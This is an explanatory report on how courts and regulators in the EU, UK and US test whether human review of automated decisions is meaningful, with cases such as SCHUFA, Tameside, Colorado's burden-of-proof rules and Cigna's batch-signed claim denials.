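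In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber on this point. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A loan applicant who had been refused asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that lenders make the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either party, because the lender doesn't know how the score works and the agency claims it made no decision.

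The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. A company that sells proposed marks to schools could face the same argument if the schools nearly always adopt them. Showing that the marks are accurate probably wouldn't be a defense, because the test is how much the schools rely on them. It is less clear how the judgment applies when a single organization both produces the score and employs the reviewer.

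### The UK's new articles and an older duty

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, whose safeguards have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

The new articles also generally allow organizations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must tell people about the decisions, hear their objections, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These safeguards and limits don't apply if an organization can show meaningful human involvement, so it matters whether an official's review in the Home Office's IPIC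 tool counts. Article 22D lets ministers decide by regulation that a type of review does or does not count.

In its guidance on AI and data protection, written for the old article, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh the AI's recommendation along with other factors and to have the authority and competence to go against it. The ICO also tells organizations to track how often reviewers accept the output. If reviewers routinely agree and can't demonstrate that they assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition matters because teachers who assess every case would also routinely agree with a very accurate grader. To distinguish careful review from acceptance without review, a school needs the audit records described earlier.

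UK public bodies must also ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it, and a signature doesn't remove that duty. The duty comes from Lord Diplock's speech in the *Tameside* case, reported in 1977. The education secretary had ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan to abolish grammar schools, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

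The argument for applying this duty to AI is that an official who adopts a recommendation without learning how reliable it is, or what the system left out, hasn't taken reasonable steps. The official's signature is no defense, because it doesn't matter here whether a person or a machine decided. *Bridges*, a 2020 case on police facial recognition, supports the same conclusion under a different duty. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not done enough to check the software for race and sex bias, even though the supplier kept its training data confidential.

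But *Tameside* is of little use to most individuals. Courts let the public body decide how far to inquire, unless no reasonable body could have thought the inquiry sufficient. The challenger has to show this, usually without having seen the logs. Ministers have also long relied on summaries from civil servants, and a court could treat an AI summary in much the same way if someone had tested the AI tool.

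### The AI Act regulates the design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, including many used for exam marking, hiring and credit scoring. Adding a human reviewer generally doesn't exempt a system. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

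For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule is the closest the article comes to requiring independent review, and it has exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 14 also requires a design that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias. The evidence that awareness helps is poor. Raters in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment followed wrong verdicts despite a warning on the screen. A provider could meet this requirement with a training slide that has no effect on overseers' decisions.

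The human's role can still affect whether the strictest duties apply. A system on the high-risk list can be exempt if, for example, it only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished, provided that it doesn't profile people. Software that tidies a teacher's completed comments might qualify, but software that proposes the mark almost certainly wouldn't. A provider that claims the exemption has to document its reasons.

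The EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. Most companies now have until December 2027, according to McClune's opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026). She complains that nobody says exactly how companies should provide the human oversight that the Act requires. Article 14 gives reviewers a way to disagree with the AI, but it doesn't deal with the daily target that makes them reluctant to disagree.

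### What Colorado's employers have to rebut

Two American states will start applying their own tests on January 1, 2027. California's regulations cover only technology that entirely or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a decision falls outside them if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The law firm Littler advises employers that such review can take a tool out of the rules, but that it may be impractical when AI ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

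Colorado's new law covers tools that guide or assist a decision if they "materially influence" it, meaning that their output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's earlier *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish solely automated processing from "human reviewed" and "human involved" processing. Processing counts as "human involved" only if a person meaningfully considers the data or output.

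Rejected applicants find it very hard to prove that a score influenced a hiring manager, so the rules that the state's attorney general adopted on November 19, 2026 reverse the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central provision. If an employer reviews a tool's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person before or during a decision, the rules presume that this output materially influenced the decision.

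In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the interviews and the work-sample review. If a manager relies on the tool's ranking alone and picks whoever came first, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

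The evidence for a rebuttal can include the following:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI's output.
- They had enough time for that review.
- They had the authority and the expertise to carry it out.
- The employer's decision went against the output.

Suppose a manager says she spent 15 minutes on each of 40 candidates' work samples, which would take ten hours. If her calendar shows two hours for the whole task, the calendar contradicts her claim. An employer that wants to rely on the rebuttal should record what the manager opened and when.

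#### Does agreement with the AI prove anything?

Business groups disputed when the rules should apply. An October draft had presumed that a tool's output influenced a decision only if the decision-maker reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalizes accuracy, since a good reviewer and a good tool will often agree.

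The objection has force, because in the earlier illustration the AI and the person agreed on 78 percent of cases while judging independently. The October trigger would have covered all of those cases if the reviewer had also looked at the score. But a presumption only settles who has to bring evidence, and the employer has the interview notes while the applicant has no evidence. The adopted trigger, as Staney quotes it, requires only that the reviewer saw the score, whether or not they agreed with it. This answers the complaint about correlation but covers more decisions.

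Crenshaw also fears that employers will stop doing human review if it no longer exempts a tool from the law. That seems unlikely under the adopted text, which rewards reviews that leave evidence. A bigger problem is that the evidence may not show what the employer needs to show. The Greek teachers and the physicians in the heart-sound trial could have proved that they reviewed the proposals, but wrong proposals still swayed them.

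An earlier draft came closer to measuring the AI's influence. In August the attorney general's office proposed two alternative standards for rebuttal. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026), the first let an employer rely on an independent judgment that the decision-maker had recorded before seeing the AI's output. The office chose the second, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, judged easier to satisfy.

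A recorded first judgment is much better evidence than a calendar entry. If a manager rated 100 candidates, then saw the scores and changed four ratings, the scores had little effect on the other 96. Recording first judgments takes longer, which is presumably why employers preferred the alternative. The adopted list doesn't seem to prevent an employer from keeping such records anyway, at least for a random sample of candidates.

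A manager's decision to hire someone the AI ranked low is good evidence that the AI didn't determine that decision, but very little evidence about the manager's other decisions. An employer could also overrule a few unimportant scores to build a record of independence.

#### What the applicant gets

If the tool is covered, the employer must send a rejected applicant an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days. If the applicant asks for more information, the employer must provide it within 15 days. If the applicant asks for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, which must be done without AI assistance.

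The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required the explanation to describe people's role too. One sample notice tells a candidate that the AI's score counted as much as the scores from the employees who interviewed them. Such a notice is useful because the candidate can check the employer's account of how it combined the judgments against what happened. The draft also required employers to disclose a score that was one of the main reasons for a rejection.

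MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft required human review only where commercially reasonable, with the presumption reversed for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs. The reviewer had to be independent of the first decision where feasible. Keeping AI out of the second review is sensible because models often repeat each other's errors, but a reviewer who knows the original score and outcome is still not independent.

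An employer that believes it can rebut the presumption may decide that its tool isn't covered and send the applicant no explanation. The applicant then has no reason to suspect that the rebuttal needs testing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and employers get 60 days to fix a violation.

Staney reports that the adopted rules aren't yet final and that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Consumer groups including EPIC had urged the state to strengthen the rules.

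### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known dispute over whether a person really made a decision involves the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures on a claim were ones it would pay for given the diagnosis. If they weren't, the system put the claim in a list for a company doctor to deny. Doctors could sign these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

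That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours. The average is consistent with a few careful reviews, but not many, because spending two minutes on just 1 percent of the claims would have used up all 100 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost services, uses simple sorting technology and no AI, and reviews claims only after treatment, so nobody is denied care. The last point is fair, but a patient whose claim is denied can still get the bill. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal.

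Whether PxDx counts as AI matters less than Cigna's answer implies, because a 1.2-second review is just as weak when the proposal comes from a lookup table. The EDPS includes systems with fixed rules in its account of automated decisions for this reason, whereas Crenshaw wants Colorado to exempt tools that apply cut-offs set by people. One reasonable argument for such an exemption is that doctors can exercise medical judgment when they write the list of accepted diagnoses. But an individual review is meant to take account of unusual patients, which a general list can't do.

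In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in federal court in California in July 2023, patients argued that their plans promised a decision by a medical director and that signing a batch wasn't one. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go forward, including claims based on the wording of the plans. The ruling decided only whether the complaint was legally adequate, not what Cigna's doctors had done or whether it was lawful.

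State lawmakers have since described the review in more detail. A California law in force since January 2025 forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the specific clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law also covers reviews after treatment, so Cigna's point about timing would not help an insurer there. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making denials, even in part, and lets its insurance commissioner inspect how reviewers use these systems.

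These laws make it hard to defend signing a file without opening it. But they set no minimum review time, and a doctor could open every file and still accept nearly every proposed denial. They also don't cover many employer health plans, because many employers fund their own plans and federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

### Can human review make a bad system respectable?

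In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argues that laws of this kind rest on a mistake, because people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies cause harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who has the last word, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

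The experiments in earlier sections partly support the first part of his argument, since reviewers catch errors but often too few to make up for a poor system. No legal test in this section requires anyone to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. A Colorado employer could prove that its managers had time, expertise and authority even if the tool they used ranked people badly.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before it adopts the tool. The public would then review that case, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

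The EDPS agrees with much of the diagnosis. In its 2025 paper, it warns that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability. But it still supports human oversight as a goal and examines what would make oversight work. It calls oversight "meaningful" if the person is in a position to improve the decision, and "effective" if outcomes improve. A Colorado rebuttal can establish that oversight was meaningful without establishing that it was effective.

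For oversight to be effective, according to the EDPS paper, the person needs enough time, suitable training, an interface that makes intervention possible, and real freedom to disagree. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system for fear that it will turn out to be right. The system should detect when a case is beyond its limits and hand it over to the person, and it should explain its output. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose definition of oversight the EDPS uses, add that the overseer must have fitting intentions. An official whose bonus depends on clearing a backlog may fail this condition even if all the others are met.

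The EDPS illustrates missing authority with the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020 to standardize grades after the pandemic stopped exams. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An advisory group existed, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so better training for its members would not have helped.

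Another reply to Green is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof and colleagues, 2023) lists several others, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and having someone to hold responsible. A student may reasonably want a teacher to hear about an illness even if the teacher marks no more accurately than the AI. The paper concludes that lawmakers should specify which of these jobs they want the person to do. A law that relies on the person to catch errors could then require measuring the share of errors they catch, and one that promises a hearing could require that the student get to speak to someone who can change the mark.
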